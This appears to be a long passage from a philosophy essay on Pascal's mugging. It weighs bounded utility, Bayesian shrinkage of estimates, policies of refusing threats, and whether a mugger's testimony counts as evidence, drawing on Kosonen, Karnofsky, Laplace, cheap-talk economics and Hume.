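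McGee grants that no mortal can make infinitely many bets, but he would find it surprising if rationality required a finite number of choices. One reader of the post compared his result to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, whose total depends on how the terms are grouped. We conclude that this sum has no value, not that there is a largest whole number. The comparison shows that McGee's proof does not force anyone to accept a limit on how much an outcome can be worth. But a person whose sums have no value still has to choose, and she needs some other theory for doing so.

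### One person's good and everyone's good

Bostrom's mugger offers one man a quintillion happy days, while Yudkowsky's threatens 3^^^^3 different people. A limit on how good one life can be would answer the first case but not the second, which depends on the number of people.

A limit on how much one life can be worth is fairly easy to believe. Suppose a woman can either live out her remaining years normally or repeat the next year for the same length of time, forgetting it each time. Most people would choose the normal life, even if next year were going to be better than average. The value of a life is therefore not just the sum of the values of its years, and a quintillion days need not be worth a quintillion times as much as one. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also appeals to introspection. When one imagines a utopia and keeps improving it, the improvements seem to matter less and less,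 whether they add happy people or make one person happier. A reader worried that this impression might only reflect how quickly people get used to pleasure.

Yudkowsky's mugger can get around a limit on the value of a single life by adding more people, and a mugger who faces only a limit on the number of people can promise one of them unlimited bliss. Stopping both requires a limit on the total good of everyone together, which is harder to accept. Pascal might grow tired of happiness after a quintillion days, but the quintillionth person saved has not had anyone else's happy days, so her life is as good for her as the first person's was for him.

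Kosonen shows that a limit on the total conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto. Under this principle, one gamble is better overall than another if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose the limit is 10^12 good lives. A coin toss will determine whether a trillion people have good lives (heads) or lives of neutral value (tails). Alice can bet on the same toss, gaining three good years on heads and losing one on tails. The bet is good for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

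But on heads the total is already about 10^12, where the formula counts extra good at only a quarter of its full value. The three years Alice would gain count as three-quarters of a year, while the year she might lose on tails counts in full. Under the theory, it would therefore be better overall if she refused the bet. Kosonen proves that any theory with upper and lower limits on total value must have conflicts of this kind, whatever individuals' attitudes to risk. Small-probability discounting violates the same principle, so the conflict is not a reason to prefer discounting.

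### Limits on how bad things can get

The victim needs a lower limit on utility as well as an upper one, because Yudkowsky's mugger threatens harm. If outcomes can be bad without limit, the mugger can make up for any credence, however small, by threatening more people. One way to set a lower limit is to give the loss of n lives a utility of −B × n/(n + B), which never falls below −B. With B at 10^12 and a credence of 10^-16, the victim's expected loss from the threat is at most 10^-4 of a life, and she can keep her five dollars.

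The price is that beyond some point, further victims hardly count. Suppose 10^18 people are being tortured, and a woman could spare 1,000 of them by getting up from a comfortable sofa. If the same formula measures the badness of torture, sparing those 1,000 is worth about a billionth of what it would be worth to spare one person who was the only victim. She may as well stay on the sofa. Kosonen discusses a similar case from Beckstead and Thomas in which a fair coin determines what happens:

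- On heads, one option produces a huge number of unhappy lives, and the other produces vastly more.
- On tails, the first option gives one person a lollipop, and the second gives lollipops to two people.

If the value of the first number of unhappy lives is close enough to the lower limit, the second option is better, because the extra lollipop outweighs all the extra misery. Kosonen calls this ethically untenable. This objection is more serious than the corresponding one about happy lives, since few people think that suffering matters less because others are suffering too.

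One possible reply is to count the victims without a limit and limit only the difference between two options. The woman would then compare 1,000 people spared with none, and get up. But this can produce circular preferences when there are three options. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and three plans would spare the following numbers of people in each state, in trillions.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
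|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Y spares a trillion more people than X in each of two states and two trillion fewer in the third. With a limit of 10^12, a difference of two trillion counts for less than two differences of one trillion, so Y is better than X. By the same reasoning, Z is better than Y and X is better than Z, so whichever plan she chooses, she prefers another.

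### Turning down a googolplex lives

A limit can also make a person too cautious. Suppose she can save n lives for certain, or take a gamble that will probably save far more but has some risk of saving nobody. If that risk is r, the gamble is worth less than (1 − r) × B, however many lives it might save. The certain option is worth B × n/(n + B). She should therefore refuse every such gamble if r is at least

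B / (n + B)

With B at 10^12 and 10^16 lives certain, this comes to about 1 in 10,000. She should turn down a 99.98% chance of saving a googolplex lives, because the 0.02% risk of failure is too high. With 10^20 lives certain, she should refuse even a 1 in 100 million risk of losing them. The more lives she can save for certain, the smaller the risk she may take to save a larger number. This is an extreme form of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

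Small harms can also outweigh enormous gains. In another of their cases, which Kosonen also discusses, a coin toss produces many happy lives on heads and one headache on tails. A second option produces far more happy lives on heads but two headaches on tails. Suppose heads produces 10^30 happy lives under the first option and a googolplex under the second. If B is 10^12, the extra lives together add only about as much value as a millionth of a life, or half an hour if a life has 20,000 days. A second headache that spoiled an afternoon would therefore make the second option worse.

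Defenders of a limit can reply with a case where caution seems right. In it, humanity must choose between growing into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If every life counts equally, the gamble has ten times the expected value, but most people would think it crazy to take it.

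This is good evidence that people do not add up lives in such choices, but it does not show that their utility has a limit. Someone whose utility was the logarithm of the number of lives would refuse the gamble too, and logarithms have no upper limit. A mugger could still exploit her by promising 10^(10^20) lives. The logarithm of that number is 10^20, so if she gave the promise a credence of 10^-16, the offer would be worth 10,000 utils to her.

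### Whether utility measures how good things are

Many of these objections assume that further lives must have little value if they add little utility, which defenders of a limit can deny. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a utility function represents someone's preferences between gambles and does not have to measure the amount of good in each outcome. A woman with a limit of 10^12 still thinks it better to save a googolplex people than a googol, and she will always save the larger number if both options are certain. Her utilities represent only how much risk she will accept to save more people.

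On this view, unbounded utility looks strange because it commits a person to fanaticism. If the victim would keep a sure good rather than take some tiny fixed chance of any prize, however large, her utility is bounded, whatever she thinks about the value of lives.

The reply explains how a person can value every life equally and still have bounded utility. But it does not answer the objections about headaches and lollipops, because those are objections to choices between gambles. A person who finds it wrong to risk vastly more misery for a second lollipop will still find it wrong after learning that utility measures only her attitude to risk.

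Some philosophers doubt that amounts of good are separate from preferences between gambles. Kosonen cites John Broome's suggestion that our idea of an amount of good may come from how we weigh benefits under uncertainty. Calling two benefits equally large would then mean that a fair chance of one exactly balances a fair chance of the other. If this is right for the total good as well as for one person's, a limit on utility is a limit on goodness, and a defender of the limit who accepts this view has to say that the quintillionth life adds less good than the first.

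If utility only represents the victim's preferences, calling it bounded gives her no independent reason to refuse the mugger. A person with bounded utility would refuse him at low enough odds, but the victim wants to know whether she should be such a person. Continuity and McGee's bets give her a reason to be, but only if her standards of rationality must also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes or infinitely long series of bets.

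## Distrusting the calculation and deciding in advance to refuse

A victim who accepts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be can still distrust the numbers in the calculation. Bostrom's Pascal multiplied 10^18 happy days by 10^-16, a probability he had made up on the spot. If such guesses tend to be wrong in a predictable direction, he should correct for that before acting on them. He might also do better to decide to refuse before any mugger appears, because a reputation for paying will attract more muggers.

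### Pulling a rough estimate towards experience

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a GiveWell blog post by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues for such a correction. One of its examples is a website that ranks beers. A plain average would put a beer with a single five-star review at the top, so the site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the overall average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one five-star review scores about 3.8, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

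Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way. From experience, a person has a rough idea of how much her actions usually achieve. Suppose this prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of s. Someone then tells her that an action is worth X, and the error in that estimate is also normal, with a spread of e. By Bayes's theorem, she should value the action at:

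X × s² / (s² + e²)

A precise estimate has a small e and gives a result close to X, while a rough estimate gives a result close to 0, where she started.

For the mugger, Karnofsky sets s at 1 and e at X, because a claim with so little evidence could easily be worth 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is X/(1 + X²), or just under 1/X. The table compares this with a cruder form of caution, in which the victim assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is accurate.

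| Claimed value X | With a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless | With Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 0.001 |
| 10^18 | 10^14 | about 10^-18 |

The mugger can defeat the cruder method by raising X, even though the method looks severe. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, a larger claim is worth less. He thinks this is right and that a threat to harm one person deserves more weight than a threat to harm 100, which deserves more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

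He does not reject expected value as a goal. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, explains in the comments that a goal can be right in principle even if pursuing it directly is a poor working method. He compares explicit calculations of this kind to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. The correction is also standard advice in decision analysis. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining estimates with a prior before choosing between options, because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate.

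### Why the bell curve matters

Karnofsky's result against the mugger depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 10, a claim of 10^18 would still be worth about 10^16 after the adjustment. For larger claims to be worth less, the error has to grow faster than the square root of the claim. Wild claims are plausibly less accurate, but the prior already assigns a low probability to large values, so the victim may be counting the same suspicion twice.

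The second assumption, the bell curve, matters more. With a spread of 1, the prior probability that an action is worth 10 or more is about 10^-23, and the probability that it is worth 1,000 or more is about one in 10^217,000. The victim has therefore almost ruled out the mugger's claim before he makes it. Suppose she keeps the bell curve but makes one exception, a credence of 10^-16 that this man will deliver whatever he promises. When he promises 10^18, the exception alone adds 100 to the expected value of paying, and she faces the same argument for paying as in Bostrom's dialogue. The formula omits this exception but gives her no reason to reject it.

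The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments. He agreed that estimates should move towards a prior, so someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he denied that the bell curve is the right distribution for the mugger, even when applied to the logarithm of the value. Karnofsky replied that he found such distributions more reasonable in these cases than Ord did, and that most of his argument did not depend on them.

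That may be true of his argument about charities, but his answer to the mugger needs a prior in which the probability of a payoff falls faster than the payoff rises. A leverage penalty gives a reason for such a steep fall, but ordinary experience doesn't give one for beings outside our universe. GiveWell's later *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses medians instead of means, because distributions with very fat tails, which give extreme values more probability, produce unrealistically high means. The median result of paying the mugger is the loss of a wallet. But using the median would also mean ignoring a 49% chance of saving a million people, so it isn't a good general guide to action.

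Someone who accepts the bell curve needs much more evidence to believe a larger claim. GiveWell recommends examining a charity from several angles, since independent estimates that agree have a smaller error when combined. If each estimate has an error as large as X, it takes about X² of them to bring the adjusted value up to half of X, or a million estimates for a claim of 1,000 and 10^36 for a claim of 10^18. A charity can avoid this requirement by letting someone visit and count the people it has helped, which gives a single estimate with a small error. Nobody can count people in another universe, so the mugger's estimate stays as rough as when he made it, and the victim's valuation would hardly change even if he tore open the sky.

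### Pascal makes a plan

Karnofsky's victim corrects an estimate someone else gave her, while *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) asks what Pascal should do about errors in his own. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the bargain he has just made. Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people with unbounded utility, and that its members always offer enough to outweigh any probability the victim names. Pascal is delighted, because every mugging will bring him more expected utility. Arnauld asks whether he would really plan today to accept such deals tomorrow.

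Pascal agrees to make a plan and bind himself to it, but planning alone doesn't lead him to refuse. However little credence he gives tomorrow's mugger, the offer will be large enough to make up for it, so the best plan is to accept every time.

The plan can differ only if Pascal expects to get that credence wrong. An offer of 10^18 days is worth 100 utils at a credence of 10^-16 and a tenth of a util at 10^-19, and few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart. Pascal starts with a simple model. Half of all muggers are of a High type, whose appearance supports a probability of honesty of 10^-16, and half are of a Low type, for whom the figure is 10^-20. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the average probability is:

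1/2 × 10^-16 + 1/2 × 10^-20 ≈ 5 × 10^-17

Suppose the mugger always offers what looks to Pascal like 1.5 utils for his 1-util wallet. If Pascal guesses High, the offer is 1.5 × 10^16 days, which is really worth about 0.75 utils, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses Low, the offer is 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is really worth about 7,500 utils, so he should plan to accept. He therefore refuses when the mugger seems more honest and accepts when the mugger seems less honest.

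Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at 5 × 10^-17. The mugger would then base his offer on that figure, and Pascal should accept every time. Arnauld answers that real impressions of people are worth something, so Pascal ought to adjust his credence somewhat, and he could easily misjudge how far.

The strange preference for dishonest-looking muggers comes from the gang tailoring each offer to the probability Pascal names. The lower his estimate, the more they have to promise, and a very low estimate is probably too low. If every mugger offered the same 10^18 days, looking dishonest would never make an offer more attractive.

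### Where planning stops helping

In the simple model, Pascal should cut a High estimate by a factor of about two. This defeats a mugger who offers 1.5 utils but not Bostrom's mugger, whose offer of 100 utils would still be worth about 50. Arnauld therefore proposes a model in which Pascal's errors are larger. Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. This biases his estimates upwards because the average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is about 3.7 × 10^-15, well above the middle value.

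Arnauld uses bell curves again, this time on a scale of powers of ten. He centres Pascal's prior for the true probability on 10^-16, with a spread of two powers of ten, and gives Pascal's errors a spread of three. Russell reports that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225. Pascal could turn down a mugger who offered a hundredfold return, but not a thousandfold one.

However, the figure of 225 does not follow from these assumptions. When Pascal estimates 10^-12, the true probability is most likely to be near 10^-15, but there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that it is above 10^-9. That chance alone adds about 2.5 × 10^-13 to the average, more than fifty times the estimate he would get by dividing by 225. The full average is about 2.6 × 10^-12, so Pascal should raise his estimate slightly instead of cutting it. A small chance of a much higher probability dominates this average,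 much as a small chance of a vast payoff dominates his decision about the wallet. If both spreads were half as wide, he should cut his estimate by a factor of about 94, so whether distrusting his own judgement makes him more cautious depends on how large his errors are.

The correction to the arithmetic strengthens the dialogue's main conclusion. Arnauld had hoped that allowing for mistakes would free Pascal from giving up sure goods for tiny chances of enormous ones, but he concedes that it changes only how large the prize must be. He also admits that Pascal should raise a surprisingly low estimate. In Arnauld's model, an estimate of 10^-20 should rise by a factor of more than 1,000.

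Arnauld thinks the method is more useful for a practical problem. He imagines people of the twenty-first century who must choose between funding nets that ward off fevers and funding a speculative project to build "magical machines" that might help far more people. These donors are trying to estimate how much good they can do, and nobody is tailoring an offer to exploit them. If they tend to overestimate small probabilities, they should plan to scale down their estimates for long shots, which could change what they fund. They can learn how large their errors are by checking how similar projects turned out. Pascal has no such record for promises about other worlds, so he cannot tell whether his errors span one power of ten or thirty.

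### Refusing threats as a policy

Pascal plans as if the number of muggers were fixed, although Arnauld has just told him that a gang is looking for people who reason as he does. A policy of refusing could make the gang look elsewhere.

Deciding in advance to refuse works best against threats made for money. Suppose threatening someone takes a mugger a dollar's worth of effort, and he demands five dollars. The threat is worthwhile only if he thinks she is more than 20% likely to pay. If he knows that she never pays, he has no reason to threaten her or to carry out a threat, so she avoids both the payment and the harm. For the policy to deter him, he must know about it in advance, and she must be willing to keep to it even if he threatens her anyway and she believes him.

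The policy of refusing threats seems to apply to Yudkowsky's mugger, since he makes one. He may also be able to find out about the policy, because if he runs our world as a simulation, he could examine his victim's mind before he speaks to her. His motive is less clear, since someone with the computing power to simulate 3^^^^3 people has no obvious need for five dollars. He might be collecting data, amusing himself, or testing people who claim never to pay. With any of these motives, he might kill the people even if he knew she would refuse.

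### The difference between a threat and an offer

Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal an exchange rather than threatening him with magic, and once he has the wallet he says, "Pleasure doing business." If he refused, Pascal would go home with his wallet.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask how things would have gone if the other person had never appeared. Carrying out a threat leaves the victim worse off than she would have been, whereas withdrawing an offer does not. A potential victim therefore has good reason to discourage threats, but if she discouraged offers, she would also lose any good ones. Pascal could adopt a policy of refusing all offers from strangers in alleys, which would protect him from a great many frauds but from nothing else. If one of the strangers were honest, he would miss out on a quintillion happy days.

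Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that blackmail is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. If two people must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one refuses to accept less than $80, the refusal looks close to blackmail. But it is not obvious how it differs from insisting on $50, or from a barista withholding a coffee until the customer pays $3.95.

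Threats are even harder to tell from offers when the people at stake are in another world. Suppose the mugger says that he was going to shut down a simulation of 3^^^^3 people tonight anyway, to save electricity, and will keep it running for five dollars. By the usual test, this is an offer if he is telling the truth, but a threat if he created the simulation only to frighten his victim. She can't observe the simulation or its history, so she can't tell which. A mugger who knows that she refuses threats but considers offers will present his demand as an offer.

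### Whether deterrence can outweigh the stakes

Even when the mugger makes a threat, the victim has to compare the benefits of a policy of refusing with the risk that a mugger will carry out his threat. The table shows the result of each policy against four kinds of mugger, assuming that the honest ones keep their word.

| Mugger | If she is known to pay | If she is known to refuse |
|---|---|---|
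| A fraud after money | She loses five dollars each time | He stays away |
| A real threatener who wants the money | She loses five dollars each time | He has no reason to threaten her |
| A real threatener whom her policy does not deter | She loses five dollars and the people live | The people die |
| A real trader | She loses five dollars and people gain | Nobody gains |

Refusing does better against the first two kinds of mugger, but it saves her only money. Suppose a lifetime of frauds would cost her $1 million. In Wilkinson's malaria example, that sum would prevent 500 deaths, so keeping frauds away is worth about 500 lives. Paying does better against the other two kinds, possibly by 3^^^^3 lives. If her credence that she is facing one of them is even 10^-100, her expected loss from refusing is vastly greater than 500 lives. So if her utility is unbounded and her credence stays fixed,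 the money she would lose to further muggings can't justify refusing.

Expected value could justify deciding in advance to refuse only if paying also endangered a comparable number of people to those the mugger threatens. Suppose that if the victim paid a mugger whose threat was real, ten others would each threaten 3^^^^3 people, and each threat had a one-in-five chance of ending in those deaths, perhaps because she would run out of money. Paying would then save 3^^^^3 people now but lead to twice as many expected deaths later, so she should refuse. Her low credence that such muggers exist makes no difference, because it reduces both figures by the same proportion.

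This is the best case for including deterrence in the calculation, but it depends on numbers nobody knows. If paying attracted only two more threats with the same chance of ending badly, the expected deaths would fall to 0.4 × 3^^^^3 and she should pay. The mugger can also name a number far larger than any she expects from later muggers, or promise that nobody will ever learn that she paid. She will doubt the promise, but the later threats would outweigh the larger number only if she were almost certain the promise was false.

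She could instead refuse all threats on principle, whatever the expected utilities. Many people would admire this, and it would protect her from Yudkowsky's mugger if she recognised his demand as a threat. But she would be abandoning expected utility theory in these cases, and she would still need an answer to Bostrom's mugger, who only offers a trade.

### An agent that alters its own utility function

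People find it hard to prove that they will never give in to a threat, but an artificial agent might be able to change its own goals and show others the change. Miller and colleagues consider an artificial general intelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips unless the machine hands over some resources. A credence of 10^-12 in this claim could be enough to make the machine comply. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine might alter its utility function so that giving in no longer maximised its utility, either by adding a large penalty for giving in or by adopting a bounded utility function.

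They name three conditions that would usually have to hold before an agent made a change like this. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of the new function. The first condition brings back the problem of deterrence, because the machine still values paperclips without limit while it is deciding whether to change. If it gives even a tiny credence to a mugger who would carry out his threat regardless, the paperclips it might lose count against the change and may lead it to decide against changing. It also has no reason of this kind to protect itself against a hypothesis nobody has voiced, because there is no mugger for the change to deter.

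## Does the mugger's word count as evidence?

In an alley mugging, unlike the silent versions of the problem, the mugger makes a claim that might count as evidence. When Bostrom's Pascal asks why he should believe in the magical powers, the mugger concedes that his word is not conclusive but says "surely it counts a least a little bit" in his favour. Pascal complains about the mugger's conduct but doesn't dispute this point. A defender of the many-muggers reply has to dispute it, because if the mugger's word makes a reward for paying even slightly more probable than a reward for refusing, the two possibilities no longer cancel.

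### Why a wizard would want a wallet

Hiller and Hasan's stranger answers that a being with such powers most likely wouldn't bother with a trifle like Pascal's wallet. A footnote to the dialogue sets this out with Bayes's theorem. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true:

P(powers | mugging) = P(mugging | powers) × P(powers) / P(mugging)

P(mugging) is the overall probability that the man would attempt the mugging, whether or not he has powers. Hiller and Hasan judge that he is much less likely to attempt it if he has powers than if he doesn't. The attempt is then evidence that he lacks powers, and they conclude that the mugger's testimony should not increase Pascal's credence in it.

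The first step is plausible, but it relies on a guess about beings nobody has met, who may have motives other than money. Powerless people hardly ever make this speech either, and the argument works only if they make it more often than wizards do.

The argument also comes too late to help Bostrom's Pascal, because he named his credence of 10^-15 after the mugger had claimed the powers, so that figure should already take the claim into account. If he now thinks it was too high and lowers it, the mugger can promise more days to make up the difference.

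### Having the powers and keeping the promise

The victim's decision should depend on whether the mugger's speech makes the good outcome more probable after paying than after refusing, not on whether it makes it more probable that the mugger has the powers. Some invented figures show how the answers to these two questions can differ.

Suppose that before the man speaks, the victim's credence that he has the powers is 10^-15. Someone with the powers would make this speech to her with a probability of 10^-6, and someone without them with a probability of 10^-3. The speech is a thousand times more probable if he has no powers, so her credence in them falls to about 10^-18. Now suppose that beings who have the powers and make the speech keep their word 60% of the time. The other 40% do the reverse, and save the people only if she refuses. With 10^30 lives at stake, the expected gain from paying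 is:

10^-18 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 10^30 = 2 × 10^11 lives

The speech was strong evidence that the mugger lacks the powers he claims, yet she now has a reason to pay worth 200 billion lives. Before he spoke, she had no idea whether a being with such powers would make anyone's life depend on her choice, or which choice would save them. Suppose she thought that one in a million such beings would save the people only if she paid, and one in a million only if she refused.

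| | Before the speech | After the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that he has the powers | 10^-15 | 10^-18 |
| Credence that he has them and will save the people only if she pays | 10^-21 | 6 × 10^-19 |
| Credence that he has them and will save the people only if she refuses | 10^-21 | 4 × 10^-19 |
| Expected lives gained by paying | 0 | 2 × 10^11 |

Her credence in the powers falls a thousandfold, while her credence in the promise rises 600-fold. In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan move from the powers to the promise as though the two had to go together. Conversely, the speech could be evidence for the powers without giving her a reason to pay. If it made the powers a thousand times more probable, but such beings kept their word exactly as often as they did the opposite of what they promised, she would gain nothing by paying.

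In the dialogue, Pascal says that the bliss seems just as likely to him whether or not he gives up the wallet, which is the claim the many-muggers reply needs. On the figures above, that means replacing 60% and 40% with 50% and 50%. Since five dollars could save 1/400 of a life elsewhere, the reply works only if the share of beings who keep their word exceeds one half by no more than about one part in 10^15.

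The chance that the mugger is simply lying doesn't help to balance paying against refusing, because a being who takes the money and does nothing adds nothing to the expected payoff of either choice. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks that about one Operator in ten would keep his promise. That is enough to favor paying if fewer than one in ten would reward a refusal.

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post disagreed about whether ordinary human honesty is evidence about such a being. One argued that the mugger is still a thinking person, so the connection between his words and his deeds should be weaker but still above zero. Another pointed out that he has no obvious reason to want to torture the people only if he does get the money. This second point is the best evidence on the mugger's side, because greed explains why a man would break his promise but not why he would do the opposite of what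 he promised. A victim can imagine beings who punish people for giving in to threats, but they would have to be as common as honest ones to offset the threat.

The speech can raise her credence only by a limited amount, which is smaller the more she expected to hear it. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* estimates that at a gathering of philosophers, where somebody may well try the mugging as a joke, being asked for the money might multiply the probability of the claim by less than 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the mugging, the factor would be at most a few billion. The post concludes that anyone the speech persuades should also have been giving money to strangers who never asked, unless the offer was close to break-even. That doesn't follow if opposite possibilities cancelled out before the mugger spoke, as in the table, where the expected gain from paying a silent stranger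 is zero.

### A witness with an interest in the number

The mugger also chooses how many lives to mention, and a fraud would choose a number that gets him the wallet. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace worked out how much less we should trust a witness who gains from being believed.

Someone draws one number from an urn that contains the numbers 1 to 1,000. A witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If he was lying, he had 999 false numbers to choose from and would rarely have picked that one. The probability that 79 came out is therefore 9/10, the same as his general honesty. But suppose he has bet on 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine:

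- He tells the truth, and the number is 79: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000
- He lies and says 79: 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000

The probability that 79 came out drops to 9/120, or 7.5%. He lies as often as before, but more of his lies now name 79. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) makes the same point about witnesses in general. A witness's overall error rate matters less than how likely that witness was to make this particular claim and be wrong.

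Laplace then turned to an argument of Pascal's, in which witnesses report that God promises an infinity of happy lives to those who obey. He compared them to a witness who announces the highest number in the urn and badly wants people to believe it. If the urn holds N numbers, the witness lies with probability q, and half of his lies name the highest number, then the probability that he is right is less than:

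1 / (1 + N × q/2)

Multiplying the probability that the promise is true by the N lives promised gives an expected value below 2/q, where q is the probability that the witness lies, however large N is. For a witness who lies one time in ten, that is fewer than 20 happy lives. Laplace concluded that the infinity disappears from the product and that Pascal's argument fails.

This credence falls as 1/N and allows for a motive to lie. It falls because the urn gives the top number only a 1/N chance of being drawn. The motive doesn't contribute to the fall, since the liar names the top number half the time however many numbers there are. Nobody drew the mugger's number from an urn, and a complexity prior gives 3^^^^3 a far higher probability than one in 3^^^^3. A victim who uses that prior can suspect the mugger as much as Laplace suspected his witness, but her suspicion will divide the expected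 payoff by a fixed factor, which a larger promise can offset.

The form of the number might also give a fraud away. In the comments on *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, the post's author argues that a universe is unlikely to contain a round number of victims, while people often invent round numbers. A mugger who says 3^^^^3 sounds as if he has made it up. He could avoid this by naming an arbitrary number of about the same size. As with Laplace's 79, hardly any liar would have picked that number, so naming it would not count against him. The author also imagines a number that works as a password, because some simple method of simulating people produces exactly that many and a fraud wouldn't know it. The person being mugged would have to know the number already to recognise it, and she cannot look into the other world to find it.

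The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging Solved* argues that, beyond some number, the mugger's threat becomes less believable than if he had never made it, because the higher the number, the more likely he is just trying to name the highest one he can. A commenter gave a reply that is correct for anyone with a complexity prior. She considered the hypothesis that someone honestly makes this threat to her, here and now. If that is true, she is certain to hear the threat, so hearing it cannot lower the hypothesis's probability. Even if the hypothesis took a googol bits to describe, its probability would be at least 2^-googol, and the number of deaths threatened would easily outweigh that.

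### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender who knows some quantity sends a message about it, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only a range in which the quantity lies, and under some further assumptions communication is more informative the closer the two parties' interests are. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A mugger who offers an unverifiable payoff can lie as much as he likes.

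Suppose every mugger wants the wallet, however many people he can save. If a promise of 10^30 lives made the victim more willing to pay than a promise of 10^20, muggers who could save 10^20 people, or nobody, would also say 10^30. Once she realises this, she learns nothing from the number. In his lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) lists this among the cases with no informative equilibrium, because the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing. That leaves a "babbling equilibrium", in which the receiver learns nothing from the message and does whatever seemed best before it arrived.

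Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker gains nothing by lying. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and earns the same whichever one a buyer takes, so the buyer can trust him about which is better. The mugger, however, cares which number he names, because he is using it to get the money.

The theory gives the victim a good reason not to be impressed by larger numbers. One reader of *Pascal's Mugging Solved* made a similar point without the theory. A stranger who says "pay me or I'll do everything in my power to hurt you" names no number, and it is hard to see why naming one should make the threat worse.

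But the theory doesn't tell her to refuse. In a babbling equilibrium she acts on the credences she already had, and if those favoured paying, they still do. The result also assumes that she knows what every possible speaker wants. Wolitzky mentions models with a "grain of honesty", in which there is some small probability that the sender just reports the truth. In the earlier example, suppose that one in a billion of the beings who have the powers and make the speech keeps its word automatically, and the rest are as likely to do the reverse as to keep it. The expected gain from paying is then 10^-18 × 10^-9 × 10^30, or 1,000 lives. An economist can safely ignore a grain of honesty that small, because the stakes in a market are not 10^30 lives. (Tearing open the sky would not be cheap talk, since a fraud couldn't do it.)

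### Hume and the tall tales

David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles set the terms for later arguments about incredible testimony. Hume said he would believe a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. The mugger's claim fails this test, but he isn't asking to be believed. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's distinction between evidence that makes a claim more probable than not and evidence that raises its probability. Hume's test is about belief, which may require more than even the first kind of evidence, while the mugger needs only the second.

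A report can support a witness's story even as it makes us doubt the witness. McGrew shows this with an example from the philosopher Robert Fogelin, in which Henry tells his friends that he has met a celebrity in unlikely circumstances. McGrew gives a prior probability of 1% to the meeting and 1% to Henry being an extravagant liar. Henry has an 80% chance of telling the story if either is true, and never tells it otherwise. Hearing the story then raises both probabilities to about 50%, because it rules out the ordinary case in which Henry is honest and has no such story to tell. In the same way, the mugger's speech can make it more probable both that he is a fraud and that he will keep his extraordinary promise.

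When Henry tells a second story about meeting an unrelated celebrity, the probability that he is a liar rises to about 99%, and the probability of the first meeting falls to about 2%. Fogelin took the example to show that we may dismiss testimony when it reports something improbable enough. McGrew answers that the number of independent stories discredits Henry, because each supports only one meeting while all of them support the hypothesis that he lies. A mugger who claimed an unrelated marvel every night would lose credibility in the same way, but one who claims a single power that explains all his promises would not, so the victim can't dismiss him on these grounds.

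### What each reply needs the answer to be

A person who refuses all threats on principle doesn't need to ask whether the mugger's word is evidence, because she decided to refuse before he spoke. But if she adopted that policy for its expected value, the question still matters, because she has to weigh the frauds she deters against the muggers who would carry out their threats.

Those who ignore small probabilities or limit value can treat the mugger's speech as evidence, provided it is weak. Under Monton's threshold, the speech must leave the victim's credence that the mugger will deliver below about 5 × 10^-16. If value is limited to 10^12 lives, her credence must stay below about 2.5 × 10^-15. At that credence, the largest possible offer is worth as much as five dollars spent on preventing malaria.

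When the leverage penalty is combined with the complexity prior, an offer whose story takes 332 bits to describe is worth 10^-100 lives before any evidence. Even if the mugger's speech made the story a few billion times more probable, the offer would be worth less than 10^-90 lives. Without the complexity prior, every offer starts out worth one life, so the victim can refuse only if the speech makes the promise at least 400 times less probable. Evidence against the mugger's powers may not do that, since the victim's credence in the promise can rise while her credence in the powers falls.

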